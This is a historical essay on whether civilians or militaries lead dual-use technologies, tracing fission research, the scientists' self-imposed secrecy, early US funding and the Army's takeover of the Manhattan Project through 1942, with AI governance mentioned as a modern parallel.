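# Do Civilians or Militaries Lead in Dual-Use Technology? The Manhattan Project and Other Cases

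## What it means for civilians or the military to lead

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission powers both electricity stations and bombs, and radar guides both airliners and missiles. People have argued since the Second World War about whether the lead in such technologies belongs to the scientists and companies who discover and build them or to the governments and armed forces that adopt them. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, is central to that argument. Mills and Mills (2020) know of no clearer example of large-scale organised research, except the Apollo programme that descended from it. The argument matters again because private companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and governments have to decide how much control over it to leave to them.

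Under the U.S. Code, a product or process is dual-use if it is "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications". Almost anything from boots to satellites meets that definition. Many writers on technology and society instead use the term for something made for a good purpose that someone could use to do harm. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) gives both senses, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for advanced AI, notes that they conflict. A machine that prints DNA is dual-use in the second sense if a terrorist could misuse it, whether or not any army wants one. The question of who leads concerns only the first sense, military and civilian use.

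In *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026), whether a technology is dual-use depends on the organisation that holds it and the problem that organisation faces, as well as on technical features. That makes dual-use technologies hard to count. *Civil-Military Patents and Technological Knowledge Flows into the Leading Defense Firms* (Acosta, Coronado and colleagues, 2020) examines 106,181 patent applications from the world's largest defence firms between 2002 and 2011. By the codes that patent offices attach to inventions, 93.7% had no military content, and on average only about 1% carried both military and civilian codes. The codes can miss dual uses, because a radio chip with a civilian code can go straight into a missile. The figures also depend on the sample, in which five firms filed more than half of the applications. Two of those firms, Hewlett Packard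 and NEC, sell mostly to civilians.

### Five roles

In a hypothetical project, a university chemist finds a thin film that changes how much heat it gives off when a current runs through it. An army wants tanks that infrared sensors cannot detect, so it pays for further work. A company makes the film in quantity. When war comes, the president decides whether to send the tanks into battle.

An actor can lead in developing a technology by making the discovery, paying for the work, carrying it out, directing it or deciding on the technology's use. When a university makes the discovery, the army funds the work, a company builds the technology and the president makes the final decision on its use, all four have a fair claim to have led.

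The story leaves out who directed the work, which means setting the goals, choosing between designs and deciding what the chemist may publish. If a colonel can order the company to drop its version for office windows, the army directs the project. If a committee of civilian engineers makes that choice, civilians direct the project, even if the army receives the reports and pays for all the work. This is the difference between government uptake and military takeover. Uptake happens when a government first puts money or staff into a discovery from outside its own ranks. Takeover happens when armed forces gain direction of the work, which requires more than helping to pay for it.

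Governments sometimes fund research without directing it. Vannevar Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, described how the American government coordinated and supported the wartime development of penicillin without dictating how any institution did its part. Bush had directed the government's wartime research agency, so he was hardly a neutral witness, but the arrangement he described is coherent.

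A funder can also set a technology's direction while paying the smaller share of the cost. In 1993 the Clinton administration launched the Technology Reinvestment Project, which gave grants for technologies with both commercial and military promise. According to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology, grantees had to cover at least half the cost, and on average they matched each federal dollar with $1.33 from elsewhere. Officials from civilian agencies ran the competitions, but the federal share came from the defence budget and a Pentagon agency managed the programme, so the panels had to justify each project first by its military value. The Pentagon's needs therefore weighed most in the selection, although companies and their partners paid more and did much of the work.

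### From discovery to use

The roles can change hands as a project matures, so it helps to fix the stages as well.

| Stage | What happens | In the invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Basic discovery | Someone finds something new about nature or mathematics; no usable device exists | The chemist publishes the heat effect |
| Feasibility | Calculations and small experiments settle whether a device could work | The army pays for a test panel (government uptake) |
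| Development | Engineers turn the effect into a working design | A colonel gains the power to set the goals (military takeover) |
| Production | Factories make the device in quantity | The company coats a thousand tanks |
| Use | Someone in authority decides where and when to use it | The president sends the tanks, or holds them back |

Uptake tends to happen around the feasibility stage, when officials can first see what the money might buy. It can happen earlier, and when government scientists make the discovery themselves, there is no distinct moment of uptake. Takeover seldom makes sense before development, because until then there is little to direct beyond a few laboratory researchers. Bush argued that only government could undertake military research because it has to stay secret, much of it has no commercial value, and it is expensive. The expense matters most once a project needs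 factories. None of these reasons shows that soldiers rather than civilian officials must be in charge, and some projects go from discovery to use without a military takeover.

An Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, similarly models the life cycle of a strategic technology with three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each with its own goals, resources and constraints. Separating firms from researchers is useful because "civilian" covers both a professor who wants to publish and a company that wants to sell.

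### Three claims about who leads

The first claim is that civilians discover a technology and the state takes it over once its importance is clear. The Manhattan Project is the usual model. If the claim holds more widely, discoveries should come from outside government, and the armed forces should start directing the work soon after officials understand what it could do. A technology that government employees discovered, or that an army funded for decades but never directed, would be evidence against the claim.

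The second claim is that militaries pioneer technology and civilians inherit it. This is called spin-off, in which technology developed for military use passes into civilian use. Issues in Science and Technology gives the integrated circuit, a whole electronic circuit on one chip, as the classic example. The Pentagon and NASA sped its way into commercial products by guaranteeing a market for it at premium prices. In that account the government bought the technology, which it could have done without discovering it.

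In 1960, American defence-related research and development made up 36% of the world total, and the federal government funded about twice as much research as American business did (Congressional Research Service, 2018). This spending made spin-off easy to believe in, but it does not prove a large civilian benefit. Jürgen Scheffran, in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), argues that people exaggerated the spin-offs. The patent data give his view some support, since about 96% of the citations in the defence firms' patents were to civilian patents and under 3% were to patents with a military component. I would not put much weight on this, because most of the citing patents were themselves civilian, secret work leaves few public patents, and the data begin four decades after 1960.

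Spin-on runs in the opposite direction, with the military adopting technology that companies developed for civilian markets. (Acosta and colleagues call it "spin in".) The third claim builds on this and holds that the lead passes to whoever has the larger market. In *Give & take*, Samuels (2006) uses Japan, where defence made up barely half of one per cent of industrial production, to explain how this happens. Japanese firms made chips in huge numbers for consumer electronics, and graphite fibre for tennis rackets and golf clubs. The experience they gained from this volume let them meet military standards of performance and reliability, often at lower cost. Samuels adds that an American security guarantee made this possible, so the success of the civilian market depended partly on the US military. Spin-on also does not transfer every role, since firms that supply materials for military aircraft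 do not decide where the aircraft fly.

These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different roles at different times. An army could take over a university's discovery in one decade, release it to industry in the next, and eventually buy it back as a commercial product.

### Bush's picture and Stokes's objection

The first claim relies on an idea about how science becomes technology, which Bush put in its most influential form. In November 1944, President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use the lessons of war research in peacetime. Bush replied the following July that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and produces general knowledge, which he compared to capital that engineers later draw on for applications. He argued that universities are the natural home of basic research because they leave scientists free to follow their curiosity,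 whereas industry and government laboratories mostly apply what is already known. In his view, basic research therefore sets the pace for technology. Policymakers came to picture this as a line from basic research through applied research and development to production, now known as the linear model.

Bush worried that the fund of basic knowledge was running low. Between 1930 and 1940, research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, almost all of it for applied work, while spending in colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. He admitted that these figures rested on arbitrary definitions. He wanted the government to fund university research but leave the universities in control of it. For weapons, he wanted a permanent civilian-controlled body that would work closely with the Army and Navy, get its funds directly from Congress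 and have the power to start military research on its own.

Congress instead divided federal research among several agencies. Stokes's *Completing the Bush Model* reports that nuclear science went to a new Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, basic science relevant to the military went to the Defense Department in 1947, and medical research went to the National Institutes of Health. The National Science Foundation, which opened in 1950, got what was left, mainly pure research in universities. In 1948 a reporter from *Fortune* magazine found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80% of the papers at a meeting of the American Physical Society. The military led American physics that year if leading means funding research, but the answer could be quite different if it means making discoveries.

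Donald Stokes, a political scientist, accepted that Bush's ideas had served American science well but thought them incomplete. His objection, which he set out at length in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), is that a great deal of research seeks understanding and use at once. Louis Pasteur wanted to know how disease and fermentation work at the most fundamental level, and he wanted to know it in order to deal with anthrax in sheep, rabies in people and spoilage in wine. On a single line from basic to applied he belongs at both ends. Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions:

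| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Stokes left this box without a name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison, on electric light) |

Stokes also argued that influence runs both ways between science and technology. Irving Langmuir, for example, became curious about the surfaces of General Electric's electronic components, which nobody had seen before the technology existed. He won a Nobel Prize for working out the physics of these surfaces, and his work also laid the basis for company patents.

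Part of this criticism applies to Bush's readers more than to Bush. Stokes points out that Bush defined basic research by its search for general laws, and that later readers turned his remark about practical ends into a definition. The criticism still matters for the question of who leads. If scientists can pursue a fundamental question with a use already in mind, an army can sponsor the discovery itself and does not have to wait for a finished result to adopt. A discovery also does not count as civilian just because it was pure, since that depends on who employed the discoverer and who paid.

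A talk at a physics meeting, *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, proposes naming the quadrant after Enrico Fermi, for work that turns existing knowledge to a new use, such as the atomic bomb. The bomb is an awkward example, since its makers plainly had a use in view and Stokes's own test would seem to put them in Edison's quadrant. Still, turning known physics into a device is a separate job from discovering the physics, and different people can do it.

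Bush also assumed that a nation that relied on others for its basic science would make slow industrial progress and be weak in trade. Stokes replied that the United States had itself made great industrial progress using European science, as Bush's report acknowledged, and that Japan had since done much the same. These examples suggest that those who make a discovery may not be the ones who profit from it a generation later.

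### What to ask of each case

Fission, radar, computing, cryptography and AI divided these roles differently. Four questions make them comparable.

- **Who filled each of the five roles?** The answer can change from one stage to the next, and several actors may share a role.
- **How long did uptake and takeover take?** Both clocks start at the basic discovery. For takeover, "it never happened" is a possible answer.
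- **Could the discoverers publish?** Publication lets foreign rivals and domestic companies repeat the work. Secrecy buys the state time, and it can hide who was first. Bush himself wanted most wartime results out as soon as the enemy could no longer use them.
- **Who led twenty years later?** Twenty years is an arbitrary mark, but it leaves time for a civilian market to grow or for an army to lose interest. The answer again has to go role by role, since a company may by then do all the building while a president still decides on use.

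## Nuclear fission from open laboratories to government money, 1933–1941

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Less than three years later President Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to find out whether the United States could build a bomb on this principle and what it would cost. Civilians did nearly all the work in between. Much of it consisted of letters, cables and meetings, because the scientists who understood the discovery had to agree on whether to publish it and find officials willing to pay for more research.

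### Why a bomb needed factories

A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus of an atom does not repel it. When a neutron enters a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two large pieces, a process called fission, which releases energy and a few new neutrons. One fission releases very little energy by everyday standards. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the number of nuclei that must split to be useful at more than 10^20. A chain reaction can reach that number because the new neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn.

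How fast the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions in the nth round. If k is 2, the eightieth round contains about 10²⁴ fissions, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, but some escape through the surface of the lump and others are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A bigger lump loses a smaller share through its surface, so there is a minimum amount, called the critical mass, that can keep a reaction going.

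Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (or variety) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and rarely splits. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more easily than fast ones, so a reactor combines natural uranium with a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. This can produce steady heat but not a powerful explosion, because the heat drives the uranium apart before much of it has split. A uranium bomb needs fast neutrons and highly concentrated uranium-235.

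The two isotopes are chemically identical, so chemical methods cannot separate them. A plant has to use the tiny difference in their weights, repeating the process many times. Ord estimates that each American uranium bomb required about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, of which only 0.7%, or 70 kilograms, is uranium-235, and that separating isotopes took about 60% of the project's budget. The alternative was plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can extract plutonium, but making it requires reactors, and extracting it requires a chemical plant that can handle intensely radioactive material.

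The sites that made uranium-235 and plutonium accounted for about 80% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4% (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*). A few physicists with borrowed equipment could show that a bomb was possible, but probably only a government at war would pay for the plants to produce its fuel.

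### Szilard's patent

The idea of a chain reaction is older than the discovery of fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, said it came to him at a street crossing in September 1933. He realized that an element that absorbed one neutron and released two could sustain a reaction. He knew of no such element, but he applied for a British patent in June 1934 and completed the specification the following April. He assigned the patent to the Admiralty so that the law on weapons patents would keep it secret, and the Patent Office did not publish it until 1949.

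Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, analysed the patent on his blog, Restricted Data. In Szilard's main example, carbon absorbs a double neutron and emits a single one, which beryllium absorbs, emitting a double neutron again. Each reaction leads to only one more, so the chain never grows, and it relies on a particle that nobody had observed. In a second version, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but that reaction consumes energy. Szilard had named uranium and thorium as possible fuels in a draft claim of March 1934, then removed the claim. Wellerstein concludes that the patent did not describe a bomb, or really a reactor, and that officials were reasonable to ignore it. One reader objected that Ernest Rutherford had proposed double neutrons as early as 1920, so the physics was less eccentric than it now looks. The objection is fair, but it gave the Admiralty no reason to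 spend money on the idea.

Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Wellerstein thinks Szilard hoped to interest the British authorities in paying for research. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's career in 2015 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, could not tell whether he meant to hide the idea or advertise it to the military. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises her study, the patent did neither. On 21 December 1938 Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the application because he could not make the process work.

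### Fission in the open

The Berlin discovery came that month. Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded it with neutrons and believed they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested at the time that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people took notice. Hahn published the Berlin result almost at once, despite his misgivings about the Nazi government. His former colleague Lise Meitner, now in exile in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks.

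Szilard, by then in New York, heard the news in January 1939 and cancelled his letter to the Admiralty. Ord reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California each also thought of a chain reaction in uranium, within about a week of one another. Nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain one.

Szilard had no job and no laboratory. His rich friends asked how sure he was that the experiment would work, so he borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend, an inventor, and rented a gram of radium as a neutron source. Columbia University let him work there as a guest for three months. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons in one afternoon, about two for each one the uranium absorbed. Fermi's group at Columbia reached the same result with a different apparatus.

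### The fight over publication

Szilard wanted to keep this from Germany. As early as 1935 he had suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results privately instead of publishing them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) uses the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried this.

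Fermi, newly arrived at Columbia from Fascist Italy, answered the first request with "Nuts!" He put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent. Szilard later said that both men were trying to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that it might become necessary to stop publishing, and that he would cable if others agreed to do so. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris and mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the plan had lapsed. On 18 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

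The Columbia physicists had sent their own papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for holding them back, and Fermi gave way to the majority. When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed because the note did not include the number of neutrons released per fission, and whether a chain reaction was feasible depended on that number.

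At the end of March, Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a fuller scheme. Scientists would keep submitting papers to journals, which would record who was first but delay publication. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised to support the scheme. Niels Bohr doubted that it would work but went along with it. A competing group in Washington agreed, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper.

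The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, since an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work on neutrons. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons were a harmless by-product of fission. Joliot-Curie still decided to publish. Weart gives several reasons. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, and his team needed to be first if they were to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact, and Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

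Their second paper, in *Nature* on 22 April, estimated between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. George Thomson in London decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote to their own. Szilard could not have kept the general idea of a bomb secret in any case. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of how scientists and the press reacted to the discovery, describes the idea as common knowledge in 1939. Scientists could still withhold measurements and methods.

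When war began in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing research on fission, but American journals continued to publish it. Szilard asked the government to act, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back his paper on graphite reactors. He then asked Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite could serve as a moderator. Fermi lost his temper, but his department head, George Pegram, asked him to comply. Louis Turner at Princeton agreed to delay a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, which was through plutonium.

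In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley researchers who had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had not seen the connection, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested the publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then writing to editors to propose that journals send papers on fission to a committee he would chair. Its members would circulate the papers by post, release the harmless ones and restrict the rest to a limited circle. He promised that authors would eventually get credit with the original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals published on fission, without government involvement. Glenn Seaborg's group discovered plutonium that winter and still sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war (Inference,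 2021).

So in the American case civilians built the first system of nuclear secrecy, and they did it before any soldier had asked them to.

### Asking for money

The scientists had begun approaching the government in March 1939. Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian refugee, argued that the matter was too serious for physicists to handle alone, and Fermi went to Washington to brief a Navy committee. According to Szilard, Fermi presented the matter cautiously, and the only result was that Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser, phoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked Gunn for funds. Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no means of supporting such research but would be glad to hear of any results.

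That same month Szilard calculated that a reactor of graphite and uranium looked promising, and he and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Queen of the Belgians. Einstein had not heard of the chain reaction, but he grasped it quickly and was willing to write to a Belgian minister. The plan changed when Szilard met Alexander Sachs, an economist who had worked for Roosevelt's New Deal. Sachs offered to carry a letter to the president in person. Szilard drafted a short version and a long one, and Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. Sachs did not deliver it until October, after Germany had invaded Poland.

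Roosevelt responded by appointing an Advisory Committee on Uranium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account the American government released in August 1945, lists its members as Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, and one ordnance officer each from the Army and the Navy. At the first meeting, on 21 October, the scientists wanted only an official blessing that would help them raise private money. When money came up anyway, Szilard mentioned about $2,000 for graphite. The Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, lectured them on how it takes two wars to find out whether a weapon is any good, and how in the end morale wins wars. Wigner politely answered that in that case Congress might cut the Army's weapons budget. Adamson told them they could have their $2,000. Further experiments brought the sum to $6,000.

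Industry was no keener. A few days earlier Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him the graphite. Its director of research said that he was a gambling man himself but was not sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money, and he asked what the practical uses would be. Szilard could not tell him, and the company offered to sell him the graphite instead. Fission did not yet have commercial value that a company could recognise.

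The $6,000 did not buy much either. *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939), a memorandum Szilard sent to Briggs five days after the meeting, proposes an experiment using about 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. The money did not arrive until the following spring. Szilard recalled that from the end of June 1939 until then, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. In February 1940 he threatened to publish his reactor calculations unless the government took an interest, which won him a second meeting. According to the Nuclear Museum, news of a large German research programme also gave the committee some momentum that April.

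Briggs appointed the most active scientists to a technical subcommittee, then told them at its first meeting that he was dissolving it. He explained that if the government spent half a million dollars and a chain reaction turned out to be impossible, Congress might investigate, and it would look awkward that the advice had come from recent immigrants. Much of this account comes from the recollections of Szilard, who had a grievance and was a good storyteller, so the dialogue may reflect hindsight. The sums and dates are less likely to be embellished.

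Matters improved somewhat in June 1940, when Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee under Bush and made the Uranium Committee part of it. The Department of Energy records that Bush approved funding for the rest of the year to study the chain reaction and all four known methods of separating isotopes. Columbia received a $40,000 contract. Szilard finally went on the payroll on 1 November, at $4,000 a year.

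### The British calculation

The Americans also lacked a convincing reason to think anyone could build a bomb in time for the war. In 1939 physicists thought a bomb would need tons of natural uranium, and hardly anyone had considered isolating uranium-235 in quantity. In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 with fast neutrons was small enough to make a weapon feasible. They sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing. A second, less technical paper, apparently for non-scientists, warned that the radiation would kill long after the explosion and that there was hardly any effective protection.

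The government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the question. Its 1941 report, which Ptak (2008) reprints, stated that work on the military uses of uranium "has been in progress since 1939". The encyclopaedia article *S 1 Executive Committee* summarises the report's two parts. One described a bomb as powerful as 1,800 tonnes of TNT. The other covered civilian uses, concluding that controlled fission could drive machines and supply radioactive isotopes.

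According to Ord, American scientists missed the crucial step for two years, not considering a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235 until the British told them about it. In the spring of 1941 the National Academy of Sciences asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to look into the "possible military aspects of atomic fission" (Compton, *Report of the Uranium Committee*). The prevailing American view at about this time was that reactors were probably feasible and bombs probably too difficult to justify the effort, Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). The British had concluded that a bomb was beyond their own means but might not be very hard for the Americans.

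The British sent the MAUD report to Washington, where Briggs filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered. He told Ernest Lawrence, a prominent Berkeley physicist, about the report's findings, and the two men argued the case in Washington, where Bush came to agree.

Bush met with Roosevelt and Vice President Wallace on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible on research and development and allowed him to explore construction needs with the Army, but production would require a further decision from the president. In this account, Roosevelt authorized less than writers often suggest when they date his approval of the bomb to this meeting.

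Compton's committee issued another report on 6 November, estimating the critical mass of uranium-235 at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough of it at $50–100 million. The most important quantity, the critical mass, was still uncertain by a factor of fifty. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush keep it in his own safe.

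### Did the Einstein letter start the project?

Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account that Einstein's letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". There was a long delay between the letter and the project. Ord divides the American programme into a period of minor commitment, from October 1939 to September 1942, and one of major commitment, from then until the end of the war. The first three years cost about $15 million and the next three about $1.8 billion, 120 times as much.

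The first period in Ord's account, which he describes as three years in a badly run committee, includes the eleven months after Roosevelt's meeting with Bush, when Briggs's committee was no longer in charge and work was speeding up. Briggs's committee therefore spent less than the $15 million. Poor management also cannot explain the whole delay. Until the British calculation arrived, American scientists had no workable design for a uranium bomb, and early in 1940 Fermi was more interested in cosmic rays. A better chairman could have bought the graphite sooner, but most of the money would still have gone to reactor research.

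Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter affected the date of the bomb. The Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission, and he thinks a similar committee would have formed somewhere in the government by 1940. He sees the British report, and what Bush did with it, as the turning point. He concedes that the committee that followed the letter may have kept a few scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. Grace agrees that Szilard and Einstein alerted Roosevelt and that this led to the committee, but finds no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration.

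*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken arms races, instead treats the letter as a call for a Manhattan Project. It argues that scientists' advocacy brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, since the United States was unlikely to have spent so much in peacetime. The decade is a guess, and $6,000 for graphite is weak evidence that the letter started a race. But the argument about advocacy doesn't depend on the letter, because scientists also changed American policy in 1941, using the MAUD report, which other scientists had written. The letter first got the US government involved, but the MAUD report better explains why the government later committed itself.

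Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, because it got physicists thinking about security and created a system of review that grew, through Bush's civilian agencies, into the Army's secrecy rules. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but perhaps had little effect on the outcome, since that project fell far behind for other reasons. MIRI notes that nobody had separately vetted her conclusions. Weart gives more weight to the withholding of the carbon measurement, and thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord's evidence makes that less likely. Soviet physicists published a correct result on graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed.

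### Who led by the end of 1941

| Role | Early 1939 | December 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Discover | Scientists in Berlin, Stockholm, Copenhagen, Paris and New York, publishing openly | Scientists in America and Britain, working in secret |
| Pay | Universities and institutes, with a private loan for Szilard | The American and British governments |
| Carry out the work | The same laboratories | Mainly universities, with engineers planning pilot plants |
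| Direct the work | Each laboratory for itself | In America, Bush and a small group of civilians |
| Decide on use | Nobody had anything to use | No bomb yet; Roosevelt alone could authorise production |

*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* names the seven men who directed the American work after Bush's reorganisation. Five were university scientists or scientific administrators (Bush himself, James Conant of Harvard, Compton, Lawrence and the chemist Harold Urey), one was Briggs, and the last was Eger Murphree, an engineer from Standard Oil. None of the seven was a soldier, but the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, sat with Bush, Conant, Wallace and the Secretary of War on the group that set broad policy. The government had begun supporting the work ten months after the discovery of fission, if its promise of money for graphite counts. Three years after the discovery,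 the military had still not taken over the work.

Officials took so long to commit serious money because they faced an unusually bad bet. Ord compares it to an auction in which every bidder pays and only the winner receives anything. A government that spent too little, or spent it on something impossible, would lose everything it had spent, and nobody could estimate the amount needed to within a factor of ten. Given that risk, Briggs, who could not settle the physics himself, was sensible to fear a Congressional investigation. Officials had to rely on scientists to estimate the odds, so it mattered a great deal which scientist was talking to them and what he could promise.

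Bush was the first person to combine a credible estimate of what a bomb would take with access to Roosevelt and the authority to reorganise the work. Fermi had the reputation but presented the bomb as a remote possibility. Szilard believed in it, but he was a foreigner without a post and had no estimate of what a weapon would take. Sachs could reach the president but had nothing more definite to show him than Einstein's warning. The MAUD Committee had a definite case, but it sat in a filing cabinet until Oliphant came to ask about it. When Bush met Roosevelt on 9 October, he still had to tell him how uncertain the prospects were, and he left with permission to find out more.

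## The army's takeover of the bomb project and its limits, 1942–1947

The Army took over the bomb project because Vannevar Bush asked it to. In the spring of 1942 Bush still ran the work from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the government's wartime research agency, with James Conant as his deputy and universities doing most of the research under contract. But the project now needed factories, which Bush's office had never built, and by the end of September an Army general had executive charge.

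### Why Bush wanted the Army

Roosevelt approved Army involvement in October 1941, and officers attended the project's meetings from March 1942 while Bush negotiated its transfer to the Army. In May 1942 Conant submitted a report that envisaged plants to produce the explosive material for a bomb. The Army's Corps of Engineers had the staff and experience to build them because it was already building camps, airfields and munitions works across the country. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the need for security was another reason to involve the armed forces. Physicists had successfully censored their own journals, but that kind of voluntary agreement could not protect a construction site with thousands of workers.

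The Army could also find large sums without attracting attention. The Department of Energy puts the project's appropriations at $14.6 million under Bush's office and $2.2 billion under the Army. In December 1942 Bush told the vice president, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, that the Chief of Engineers had supplied the Army's first $85 million from construction funds he already controlled (*Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, 1942). Bush wanted the Chief of Engineers to have authority to sign contracts for more money than he had, and wanted the president to request at least $315 million more from Congress early in 1943. Congress voted the money within the War Department's budget without learning its purpose. Bush, Stimson and Marshall briefed a few congressional leaders only in 1944.

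In 1942, government boards rationed steel, copper and other scarce materials by giving each war project a priority rating, and projects with low ratings had to wait even if they had money. Bush warned that without the highest ratings, nobody could predict when bombs would be ready, and the delays might make the project useless for the war. A general in the War Department was better placed than a professor to argue with other generals for those ratings.

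None of this required a soldier to choose between scientific methods, and Bush did not think he was giving up his say. According to Atomic Archive, he hoped scientists would have better access to decisions than they had when his office and the Army worked in parallel.

### Groves and the committee above him

The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in the summer of 1942 and named it after the New York borough where its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, had his office. Progress was slow, and in September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in overall command. Groves's Army superiors chose him, although Zachary Lerangis, in Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), credits Bush with bringing him in. After their first meeting, Bush doubted that Groves had enough tact for the job.

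On 23 September Stimson held a conference that placed a new Military Policy Committee over Groves. Bush chaired it, with Conant as his alternate, and listed the other members as Rear Admiral William Purnell, Major General Wilhelm Styer and Groves himself. The committee was responsible for developing and manufacturing the bombs and for "the plans for their use as a weapon". According to the encyclopaedia article *Military Policy Committee*, Stimson had wanted seven or nine members, but Groves held out for three, a number he could keep informed, and Stimson later replaced Groves with Styer as the Army's member. In both accounts, the chair was a civilian and officers outnumbered him. Above the committee, Roosevelt's small policy group kept authority over broad policy.

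According to its minutes for 10 December, the Military Policy Committee (1942) decided that Groves would arrange for a gaseous diffusion plant of 4,600 units, with the Kellogg Company as engineers. Work on plutonium, which the University of Chicago led, would go ahead "full blast" at an isolated site near power and water. An electromagnetic plant would begin with 500 tanks.

Civilian engineers had shaped these choices. In November a review committee with long industrial experience had examined the whole project as a manufacturing problem. It thought diffusion had the best chance of success and plutonium might be quickest. It considered the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity, because producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 cells. It recommended a pilot plant of 110 cells, but the Military Policy Committee was in a hurry and ordered a much larger plant.

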